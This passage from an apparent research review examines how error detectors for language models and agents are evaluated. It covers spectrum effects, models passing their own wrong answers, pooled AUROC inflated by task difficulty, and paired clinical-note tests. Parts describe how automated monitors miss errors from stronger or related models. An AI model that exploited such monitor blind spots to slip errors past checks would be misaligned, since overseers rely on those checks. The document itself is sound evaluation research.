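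The comparison is less controlled than Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Pandit and colleagues discarded some solutions, such as those with only a few long steps, so the three models' remaining solutions do not cover exactly the same problems. The labelling rule may also affect the results. Every later step that relies on a mistake also counts as wrong, so a detector that notices an early mistake can flag many steps at once. A model whose solutions tend to fail early could therefore appear to make errors that are easier to detect.

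Detectors can score much lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, an older benchmark that also tests whether they can find the first wrong step in a solution. ProcessBench uses weaker models and mostly easier problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, got 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it found the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions in Hard2Verify.

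The failure rate cannot explain these declines. Both benchmarks score a detector by the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error and the share of correct solutions that it passes, and neither depends on how often the checked model fails. But the problems, the checked models and the standard of proof all changed between the benchmarks, so the declines do not show how much harder the stronger models' errors were to find.

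### Errors that a model repeats

Some errors are hard to find because the model makes them every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original answer. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

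Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, so the failure rate could not affect the result. The following AUROCs are for science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, from repeated samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
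| Model's own probability that the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy's performance dropped the most on self-consistent errors because, like RadFlag, it treats agreement among samples as a sign of correctness. But the other detectors also did worse on these errors, even the probe, which doesn't use repeated samples.

AUROC can therefore change with the checked model. If the correct answers stay the same, the AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by that kind's share of the errors. The next table gives this average for two of the detectors, with assumed shares of self-consistent errors.

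| Share of errors that are self-consistent | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The ranking reverses when self-consistent errors make up about 42% of all errors. Researchers might therefore prefer semantic entropy if they tested both detectors on a small model, but the model's own probability if they tested them on a larger one.

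A second model can help detect errors because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a second probe on another model's activations as that model read the answer, and combined the scores of the two probes. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 on self-consistent errors and from 0.92 to 0.94 on inconsistent ones.

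### Detectors that check their own model's errors

If models repeat their own errors, a model may be especially bad at finding errors in its own work. The olympiad results don't show whether this happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a smaller share of its own wrong steps than of the other models' wrong steps, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so those errors may have been hard for any detector to find.

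*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations in a study of medical images. Six small open models answered questions from five datasets, and each model then checked the wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. The statistical analysis adjusted for some detectors passing more answers than others and for some models' errors being easier to pass, so neither difference could explain any remaining tendency of models to pass their own errors.

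All six models were more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for another model's wrong answer. For example, if a detector had a 60% chance of passing a particular error from another model, its chance of passing the same error of its own would be 78% with an odds ratio of 2.3 and 93% with an odds ratio of 8.5.

Part of the effect is a general preference for the model's own answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, Jin and colleagues found that models passed their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, on average. For correct answers, the difference was 10.5 points. A model checking itself therefore behaves partly like a detector with a more lenient threshold. It is also worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones, since the extra 7.1 points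 on wrong answers lower balanced accuracy by about 3.5 points.

The evidence for that extra effect is weaker. The average difference has a 95% interval of 2.2 to 12.0 points, but the difference was close to zero for two of the six models and negative for a third. When Jin and colleagues compared odds and corrected for multiple tests, the difference was not statistically significant for any individual model.

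Models may pass their own errors because they have the same blind spots when checking as when answering, or because the style of the answer is familiar. Jin and colleagues did not establish why, but another of their experiments supports the first explanation. When they asked each model to answer the question again without seeing its original wrong answer, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. A model that would make the same mistake again has little reason to reject it, even if it doesn't recognise the answer as its own.

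### Separating strength, kinship and difficulty

In all these studies, a detector's sensitivity depends on which model made the errors. Several causes are possible, and the studies don't separate them.

In the fall from 0.68 to 0.17, for example, the second checked model was stronger than the first, but it was also more closely related to the detector, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B both come from Alibaba and Llama 3.1 8B comes from Meta. Strength must matter to some extent, because nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' detectors showed the decline, including those from other developers. But the shared developer may have made this fall larger. Zhou and colleagues cite a concurrent study that found checking across model families especially effective.

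Tan and colleagues' results suggest that kinship matters less than the strength of the second model, at least for probes. When they checked Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model gave these results:

| Size of the second model | Same family (Qwen) | Different family (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.836 | 0.845 |
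| 70 or 72 billion parameters | 0.869 | 0.879 |

The larger models added about three points more than the small ones, while a different family added only about one. But the comparison covers only one checked model and one dataset, and the gaps between families are small enough to be due to chance.

Jin and colleagues' analysis deals with kinship more directly, but their six models all have between about 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about model strength. Their detectors also passed 71% of wrong answers on average, and a sample of other datasets suggests that false passes are more common with medical images than with general ones. The size of the own-error effect may therefore differ for text or for stronger models.

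Zhou and colleagues compared errors on the same problems, but in an ordinary test set a stronger model's errors come from harder problems. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on the sensitivity of most of their detectors. The two reasoning models, however, found errors more easily on easier problems. A stronger model could reduce the sensitivity of such detectors both because its errors are more subtle and because they occur on harder problems.

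### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers have known since the 1970s that a test's sensitivity depends on which patients take it. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a study would overstate a test's value unless it included a broad enough range of both sick and healthy people. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which had both caused early optimism and later disappointment. The problem became known as spectrum bias.

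Introductory texts still often treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed, although both can vary. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to consider them "inherently stable", though it adds that they can vary with the population and study design. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces the problem to the usual definition of sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, which does not specify which people. That share can differ between populations if, for example, the disease is more severe in one of them.

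*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses a simulation to show how sensitivity can change with prevalence. A person counts as having the disease if a continuous trait, such as blood sugar, exceeds a limit. If the population average falls, fewer people exceed the limit, and those who do tend to exceed it by less, so the test misses a larger share of them. Healthy people are then further below the limit on average, so the test gives fewer false alarms. In the simulation, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30%, and the likelihood ratios, which measure how far a result changes the odds of disease, varied tenfold.

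Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. As the checked model became stronger, its errors became less obvious and sensitivity fell, while specificity rose slightly. The medical explanation is only an analogy, because reasoning errors do not lie on a single scale as blood sugar levels do. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were harder to find than GPT-5's even though Gemini solved fewer problems, which would not be expected if errors differed only in severity.

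Sensitivity can differ between groups without any of the estimates being wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* mentions a proposal to call this a "spectrum effect" instead of a bias, because an estimate from a narrow group of patients is still valid for that group. Likewise, 0.68 and 0.17 can both be correct sensitivities for Qwen2.5-72B. It would be a mistake to report either figure without naming the checked model, or to apply it to a model that makes different errors.

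Own-error acceptance has no close medical counterpart, because a blood test does not cause the disease it tests for. A language model, however, can both make an error and judge it. If the errors in a test set came from other models, the test set may therefore overstate how well a detector will check its own model's answers, even if it covers a wide range of errors.

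## How pooling tasks and models inflates ranking scores

Changing only the share of wrong answers does not change AUROC. But researchers often pool answers from many tasks, and sometimes from several checked models, whose failure rates differ. Most of the wrong answers then come from the hard tasks or the weak models. A detector can rank most wrong answers above most correct ones just by recognising which task or model they came from, even if it cannot tell a wrong answer from a correct one to the same question.

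### Two tasks with ten attempts each

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a detector ignores what the agent does and gives every run its task's failure rate as an error score, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

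Pooled AUROC compares each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs, which makes 100 pairs.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |

Each tie counts half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within-task AUROC uses only pairs of runs by the same model on the same task. All 18 of those pairs are ties, so it is 0.50.

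If the example detector had its usual sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 on both tasks, its AUROC would be 0.85 both within each task and across the pooled tasks. It would therefore rank lower on pooled AUROC than a score that cannot tell failed runs from successful ones within either task.

Pooling can also lower a good detector's score. Suppose a detector ranks the runs within each task perfectly but gives every run of the easy task a higher error score than any run of the hard one. Its AUROC is 1 within each task but 0.19 when the tasks are pooled. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling test sets of different difficulty can reverse the ranking of two methods, and averages the scores from the separate test sets instead.

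Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two parts, where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

With two tasks, w, the share of pairs that come from the same task, is 18%. With 250 easy tasks and 250 hard ones of the same kind, w falls to 0.07%, while the difficulty score's pooled AUROC stays at 0.90. If the score then ranked every same-task pair correctly and the other pairs stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.001.

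A small w does not prove that a high pooled AUROC comes from recognising hard tasks, because a detector that judges the runs themselves would also do well at comparing runs of different tasks. Pooled AUROC cannot show which ability a detector has.

Sensitivity and specificity have the same weakness. Suppose a detector flags 80% of runs on the hard task and 10% on the easy one, regardless of whether they fail. Over many runs, its pooled sensitivity is 0.73 and its specificity 0.83, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.50 on each task separately.

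Medical researchers had already found that pooling can inflate scores. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% from the other, so ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on the pooled X-rays, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems. Another network, trained to recognise the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two systems. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia much more common in one system's X-rays than in the other's, the score rose on new X-rays from both systems, but the gain did not carry over to a third hospital system.

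### Repeated runs by the same agent

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues studied how much this affects error detectors for agents, using public collections in which the same agent attempts the same task several times. Most of their results come from three of these collections.

| Collection | Checked models | Runs | Failure rate | Model–task pairs with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 83% | 22% |
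| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 52% | 28% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 58% | 22% |

The first two contain programming tasks, and LiveClawBench covers ten subject areas. For activation probes, the researchers used a fourth collection, in which two open models each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times.

More than 99.93% of the pairs behind pooled AUROC compared runs of different tasks or different models. The researchers built a "difficulty oracle" to see how high a score could go without any information about the run. It scores each run by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, the same kind of score reached 0.894, and adding information from the whole run raised it only to 0.923. Published AUROCs for agent error detectors are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

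The oracle needs a record of earlier attempts, which a developer may not have. On the two programming collections, a predictor based on the task's text and its code repository reached only about 0.60 to 0.62. The oracle therefore shows how high a score could go from difficulty alone, and not how much of any particular detector's score comes from it. For that, the researchers compared pooled and within-task AUROC for detectors that read the run so far. These are the results on SWE-agent:

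| Turns completed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

On SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two to twenty turns, while pooled AUROC was about 0.66. On LiveClawBench, the detectors scored 0.73 to 0.75 pooled and 0.50 to 0.54 within task. A predictor that used only the benchmark's difficulty labels and subject areas, with no information about the run, had a higher pooled score of 0.83.

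Detectors from other research groups showed the same gap. EarlyEval, which is meant to predict failure early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had taken any steps. Its within-task AUROC at that point was exactly 0.50, and it was still below 0.58 at the end of the run. The probes on activations had an average within-task AUROC of about 0.51. For one of the two models, the test was sensitive enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

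Part of one published result, for the detector Automata, had a different cause: the timing of its predictions revealed each run's final length. Automata made its prediction after a fixed fraction of the run, such as the first quarter, and that point can't be identified until the run has ended. Its score on SWE-agent was 0.63 at that checkpoint but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

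Failures became easier to recognise later in the run, as the table shows. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the improvement was not only due to short runs dropping out.

Weaker agents' failures were also easier to recognise. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as model capability rose (correlation −0.66). It was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This fits the evidence that stronger models make less obvious errors. Differences in task difficulty between failed and successful runs cannot explain the pattern here. The figures for individual models are uncertain because each is based on only about 29 tasks on average.

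### Predicting success from the first four tokens

Several research groups have reported that a probe can predict early in a model's reasoning whether the final answer will be correct. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that these experiments compare answers to different problems. If the model attempts each problem once, w is zero, and pooled AUROC contains no comparison between two attempts at the same problem. Even a high score could then come entirely from differences in difficulty between problems.

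Bulut tested this using a public set of 128 mathematics problems, each with 256 attempts by a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A probe on the activations at the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 in an earlier study. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts, the same probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527. The within-problem AUROC stayed close to chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens.

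Scoring each attempt by how often the model solved the same problem in its other attempts worked much better than the probe, with a pooled AUROC of 0.981. In a much larger collection of 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1, the same method reached 0.873, although most problems had only one other attempt.

Activations may still contain information about the attempt. A probe that Bulut trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. On three of the 22 problems, probes trained separately for each problem scored between 0.78 and 0.92 from the fourth token. On two of those problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first.

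### Mixing several checked models

Comparing only runs of the same task does not remove the inflation if the runs come from different models. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied seven recent models that had each attempted the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. They trained simple text classifiers to predict failure from the steps so far, without giving the classifiers the identity of the task or model. After 20 steps, two typical classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.63 when all runs were pooled and 0.61 when only runs of the same task were compared.

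A score that contained only the model's usual failure rate did better than the second figure on the same comparisons, at 0.72. It always rated the weaker model's run as more likely to fail, and the failed run came from the weaker model in 72% of the pairs. The second figure therefore doesn't by itself show that the classifiers recognised failing runs.

Shi and Assunção therefore split the pairs by which model had failed. When the weaker model failed and the stronger one succeeded, the classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.69. When the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, they scored 0.42, which is worse than chance. A detector that recognised failing runs should do better than chance in both cases. The classifiers had apparently learned to recognise the models by their style of work. Once the researchers accounted for task difficulty and model ability, the classifiers added nothing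 measurable.

The classifiers were simple, so a better detector might find more. The result also depends on how much the models differ. In a larger set of 23 models, ranking runs of the same task by each model's usual failure rate alone scored 0.82.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026) found both effects in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* while testing methods for predicting which tasks models would solve. Assigning every task the same difficulty still gave an AUROC of 0.715, because the predictions could differ between models. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, even though this method cannot distinguish tasks within a benchmark.

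### A rule that reads only the step number

Some agents state their confidence at every step, and researchers may then score each step separately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent carries out household tasks. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B gave its confidence that it would complete the task, and the step counted as a success or a failure depending on how the run ended.

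A rule that uses only the step number, treating later steps as more likely to belong to a failed run, had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the agent's own confidence. The rule works because failed runs last longer. The agent completed the task in 20% of its runs, but those runs contributed only about 5% of the steps, so failed runs must have been four to five times as long on average. Nearly all the late steps therefore belonged to failed runs.

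In the first three steps, which almost every run includes, the rule's AUROC fell to 0.50, while the agent's confidence still had 0.69. Comparing runs of the same task does not remove the problem, because failed runs are still longer. Over all steps, the rule's within-task AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the agent's confidence. Hathidara therefore also compared runs of the same task only at the same step number, where the rule can do no better than chance. The agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.63 in this comparison, so it contained some information about the run.

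Hathidara then trained the agent to give more accurate confidence estimates. Four versions of the training raised pooled AUROC in the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10, but none produced a detectable improvement within tasks. The agent had mainly learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. But in a second game, TextWorld, within-task AUROC in the first three steps rose by 0.07.

### When recognising difficulty is useful

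A detector that recognises hard tasks can be useful for choosing between tasks. For example, someone with time to check only some of a model's answers should start with the tasks the model usually gets wrong. Pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure here, as long as the test set has the same mix of tasks as the real work.

Knowing how difficult tasks are also helps a developer decide how to allocate computation. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget of 2 million tokens. The agent solved 53 tasks when it worked through them in order, and 162 when their method favoured tasks that another model had found easy. That is close to the 173 it could have solved if its own success rates had been known in advance. However, the method was given the average number of tokens each task would use, which a developer would normally have to estimate.

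Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, used a model's certainty early in its answers to decide how many answers to generate for each question, and its certainty near the end to weight each answer's vote. Compared with a simple majority vote over 256 answers, this used 82% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%.

A confidence score can separate easy questions from hard ones well without helping to choose between answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a score that gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. Using this score to weight votes would not change the result, because all the answers to a question would have the same weight.

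The difficulty score can mislead a developer who wants to know which runs to repeat. In the example with two programming tasks, suppose the agent's chances of success are 90% and 10%. The score flags the runs on the hard task, where another attempt would probably fail again. It passes the one failure on the easy task, where another attempt would probably succeed. Shi and Assunção argue that the right response depends on the cause of the failure. A hard task may need a person, a weak model may need to be replaced with a stronger one, and only an unlucky run is worth repeating.

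Stopping a run early also requires information about that run. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues simulated detectors of varying quality that could stop a run after five turns, and added them to the method that chose between tasks. For one agent, stopping runs began to help when the detector's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million. The early detectors they tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect detector brought no benefit at budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens. These thresholds come from replayed runs and depend heavily on the budget, so they are not a general standard.

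### Tasks with only one outcome

Within-task AUROC requires tasks on which the same model has both failed and succeeded. If the model fails a task with probability π on each independent attempt, the probability that r attempts include both outcomes is:

1 − π^r − (1 − π)^r

| Failure rate on the task | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% or 95% | 10% | 19% | 40% |
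| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |

If a model fails each task in 95% of attempts, about four tasks in five would be unusable after four attempts because every attempt would fail. In ALFWorld, only 20 of 128 tasks had both successes and failures. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the same agent succeeded in about 1% of its runs, only two or three tasks had both, too few for Hathidara to estimate within-task AUROC.

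The unusable tasks may also contain many of the errors. In Shi and Assunção's data, 45% of the failures were on 64 tasks that none of the seven models solved. Comparing runs of the same task cannot show whether a detector would recognise those failures.

If the checked model is weak, the tasks on which it both succeeds and fails are mostly easy, and if it is strong, they are mostly hard. Within-task AUROCs for a weak and a strong model are therefore computed on different sets of tasks. Comparing the models only on tasks where both have mixed outcomes would solve this, but it leaves even fewer tasks. When Hathidara compared the ALFWorld agent before and after training, only 7 to 13 tasks qualified for each version of the training.

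The average also depends on how much weight each task gets. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues weight each task by its number of pairs of one failed and one successful attempt, so among tasks with ten attempts, one with five failures has a weight of 25 and one with a single failure has a weight of 9. This favours tasks of medium difficulty. The three problems on which Bulut found a strong early signal accounted for only 84 of 2,178 failures, so they had little influence on an average weighted by failures.

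A difficulty score based on a model's other attempts at the same task can make AUROC too low. In the two-task example, a successful run on the easy task has one failure among the nine other attempts, while the failed run has none, so the failed run gets the lower error score. This also happens on the hard task. Within-task AUROC is therefore 0 instead of 0.50, and pooled AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.81. As Bulut notes, this is an effect of the calculation, and the correct within-task reference for a score without information about the attempt is still 0.50.

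With only one attempt per task, researchers can still test whether a detector improves on a prediction made from the question alone. Bulut did this with two small models on mathematics problems. The question's difficulty level, topic and length, along with the model's identity, gave an AUROC of 0.83, and adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The test set had only 17 problems, and the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the experiment could not rule out a useful signal.

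## How test sets are balanced, planted with errors and labelled

When a model rarely fails or rarely succeeds, researchers have four main ways to increase the rarer class's share of the test set. Three of them also change how hard the answers are to judge.

| Method | What researchers gain | What changes besides the failure rate | Can they convert results to the natural failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
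| Resample answers to an even split | A smaller test set, and accuracies that are comparable between test sets | Nothing, if they sample at random within each class | Yes |
| Choose harder or easier tasks | More answers of the rarer class | The difficulty of both wrong and correct answers | Only with separate results for each level of difficulty |
| Switch to a weaker or stronger checked model | More answers of the rarer class | The kinds of error | No |
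| Plant errors in correct texts | Any number of errors, of known type and position | The errors no longer come from the checked model | No |

### Resampling to an even split

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong. Researchers keep all 400 wrong answers and draw another 400 at random from the 9,600 correct ones. On this balanced set, the example detector flags 320 of the wrong answers and about 40 of the correct ones. Its precision is 89% and its accuracy is 0.85, compared with 0.50 for a detector that gives every answer the same label.

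Random sampling within each class leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUROC the same on average, so readers can convert the other scores to the original failure rate, but only if the researchers report it. Each correct answer in the sample stands for 24 in the full set, so the 40 false alarms stand for 960, and precision at the original failure rate is 320 / (320 + 960), or 25%. The same weights work for F1 and AUPRC.

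Resampling makes the converted figures less certain. With 400 correct answers, the false-alarm rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the converted precision could be anywhere from 21% to 32%. With all 9,600 correct answers, the range would be 24% to 26%. Resampling also adds no new errors, so the sensitivity estimate still depends on the same 400 wrong answers, and copying them would add no information. The method is therefore most useful when the detector is expensive to run.

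Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, studied whether a model hallucinates less when the words of a question or answer are common in its training data. They resampled because the model's failure rate differed between their three question-answering datasets. They drew equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers from each dataset, trained small classifiers on 80% of them and measured accuracy on the rest.

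A threshold on the model's confidence was 76% accurate on the TriviaQA dataset, with a standard deviation of 2 points over five repetitions. On NQ-Open, it was 64% accurate, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Chance alone would produce a spread that wide in a test set of about 15 answers, although retraining the classifier each time may also have contributed. The largest gains from the word counts are therefore uncertain, because they were on NQ-Open, where one classifier's accuracy rose from 59% to 73%.

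If these results were converted to a natural failure rate, they would apply only to answers of at least two tokens, because Zhang and colleagues left out shorter ones. They also trained their classifiers on data in which half the answers were wrong, so the classifiers would need a higher threshold for a model that rarely fails.

### Changing the tasks or the checked model

Harder tasks, such as those in ReaLMistake, produce more errors, but detectors also raise more false alarms on correct answers to hard problems.

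Suppose 90% of a model's ordinary tasks are easy and it fails 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it fails 60% of those, so it fails 7.8% overall. A detector flags 80% of wrong answers at both levels, but passes 95% of correct answers to easy tasks and only 70% of correct answers to hard ones. Researchers who test it only on hard tasks will measure a specificity of 0.70. If they use that specificity to predict the detector's precision on ordinary tasks, at a failure rate of 7.8%, they will get 18%. The actual precision is 53%, because nearly all the model's correct answers are to easy tasks, where the detector raises fewer false alarms.

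They could have avoided this mistake by also testing easy tasks and reporting the results for each difficulty level separately. A reader could then weight the results by how often each level occurs in ordinary use. This works only if the researchers sample tasks at random within each level. If they keep only the problems that a particular model got wrong, or the answers that fooled an earlier detector, the sample no longer represents its level.

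Testing a detector on a weaker model's outputs is an easy way to get errors that a model really made. But a stronger model's mistakes are usually harder to find, so adjusting for the failure rate won't make the results apply to it.

### Planting errors

Researchers can also insert errors into correct texts. This gives them as many errors as they want, and they know what each error is and where it occurs. They can then test the detector on both versions of each text. The two versions have the same topic and nearly the same length and difficulty, so the detector can't do well merely by recognising hard cases.

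Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those made by the model being checked. A crude substitution may clash with the rest of the text, while a model's own error often fits the reasoning around it. Researchers also decide how common each type of planted error is in the test set. If they know the natural mix of types, they can reweight the results to match it, but they still have to assume that a planted error is as easy to find as a natural one of the same type.

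### Clinical notes in pairs

Zhang and Beheshti (2026) ran the largest of the recent paired tests in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. They asked 15 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, five of them specialised in medicine, whether a clinical note contained an error. The notes came from four test sets in three languages.

| Test set | Language | Pairs |
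|---|---|---|
| MEDEC MS-Test | English | 286 |
| MedErrBench-EN | English | 104 |
| MedErrBench-CN | Chinese | 100 |
| MedRECT-JA | Japanese | 190 |

The two notes in a pair describe the same case but differ in one statement. For example, one note might name the correct bacterium as the cause of an infection and the other a wrong one. The models were given one note at a time and weren't told about the pairs. Each model judged the notes in every test set four times, with two prompts and two ways of sampling the answer. One prompt was neutral, and the other told the model to prefer "no error" if the evidence was ambiguous.

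Many of the models looked moderately good on F1, with scores of up to 0.80. In 178 of the 240 runs, F1 was above 0.5 while balanced accuracy was 0.6 or lower. Zhang and Beheshti therefore introduced a stricter measure, the both-correct rate, which credits a model for a pair only if it flags the faulty note and passes the clean one. Tossing a fair coin for each note would be right on both notes in 25% of pairs. For the Japanese set, where 190 of the 295 notes contain errors, they use a chance level of 22.9%, the rate expected from flagging 64% of the notes at random.

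Thirteen of the 15 models scored below 25% on average across the four test sets. The following table shows six of them. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of pairs that a model got exactly backwards.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both correct | Both wrong (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 69% | 51% | 28.0% | 7% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47% | 74% | 25.7% | 5% |
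| MedGemma 27B | 61% | 56% | 23.1% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 51% | 20.0% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 21% | 10.2% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 7% | 4.6% | 3% |

Scores were low partly because most models flagged too many notes. A model gets a pair right only if it judges both notes correctly, so its both-correct rate can't exceed its specificity or its sensitivity. Gemma 3 4B passed only 7% of the clean notes, so it could get at most about 7% of pairs right.

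The similarity of the two notes lowered the scores further. If a model's verdicts on them were independent, its both-correct rate would equal its sensitivity times its specificity, which averaged 21.9% across all models and test sets. The actual both-correct rate averaged 15.4%. The notes share almost all their text, so a model that finds something suspicious in one is likely to find it in the other.

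This second effect means that a score below 25% doesn't show that a model is worse than guessing. A coin gets 25% of pairs right and another 25% backwards. MedGemma 27B got 23% right but only about 6% backwards. When it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was right about four times in five. The difference between the two shares has a simple meaning:

share both correct − share both wrong = sensitivity + specificity − 1

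This score, which was also applied to Finley's tornado forecasts, is 0 for any constant or random detector. MedGemma 27B scores about 0.17 and Gemma 3 4B about 0.01. The models are poor detectors, but only Mistral 7B does worse than chance on average, scoring slightly below 0. Several others are so close to 0 that they may have no skill.

The both-correct rate is most ambiguous for weak detectors. For a given sensitivity and specificity, it must lie between their sum minus 100% and the smaller of the two. The example detector would therefore score between 70% and 80%, regardless of how its verdicts were related. A detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 50% could score anywhere from 0% to 50%.

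### Why more flags raise F1 and lower the pair score

The effect is easiest to see in a detector that flags a fixed share of notes at random. If half the notes contain errors, it gets these scores:

| Share of notes flagged | F1 | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 70% | 0.58 | 21% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0% |

Extra flags raise F1 because they increase sensitivity while precision stays at 50%, but they lower the both-correct rate because fewer clean notes pass. Below a flagging rate of 50%, extra flags would raise both scores, but most of the models flagged more than half the notes.

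The real models showed the same pattern. Across the 60 combinations of model and test set, the share of notes flagged correlated at +0.85 with F1 and −0.49 with the both-correct rate. On three of the four test sets, none of the three models with the highest F1 was among the three with the highest both-correct rate. On MS-Test, the three models with the highest F1 each flagged about 95% of the notes and had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

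Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini, a commercial model from 2025, on MS-Test. GPT-5 mini did far better than the other models on both-correct rate (42%) and balanced accuracy (0.69), but its F1 was 0.66, lower than the 0.69 that flagging every note in the test set would have scored.

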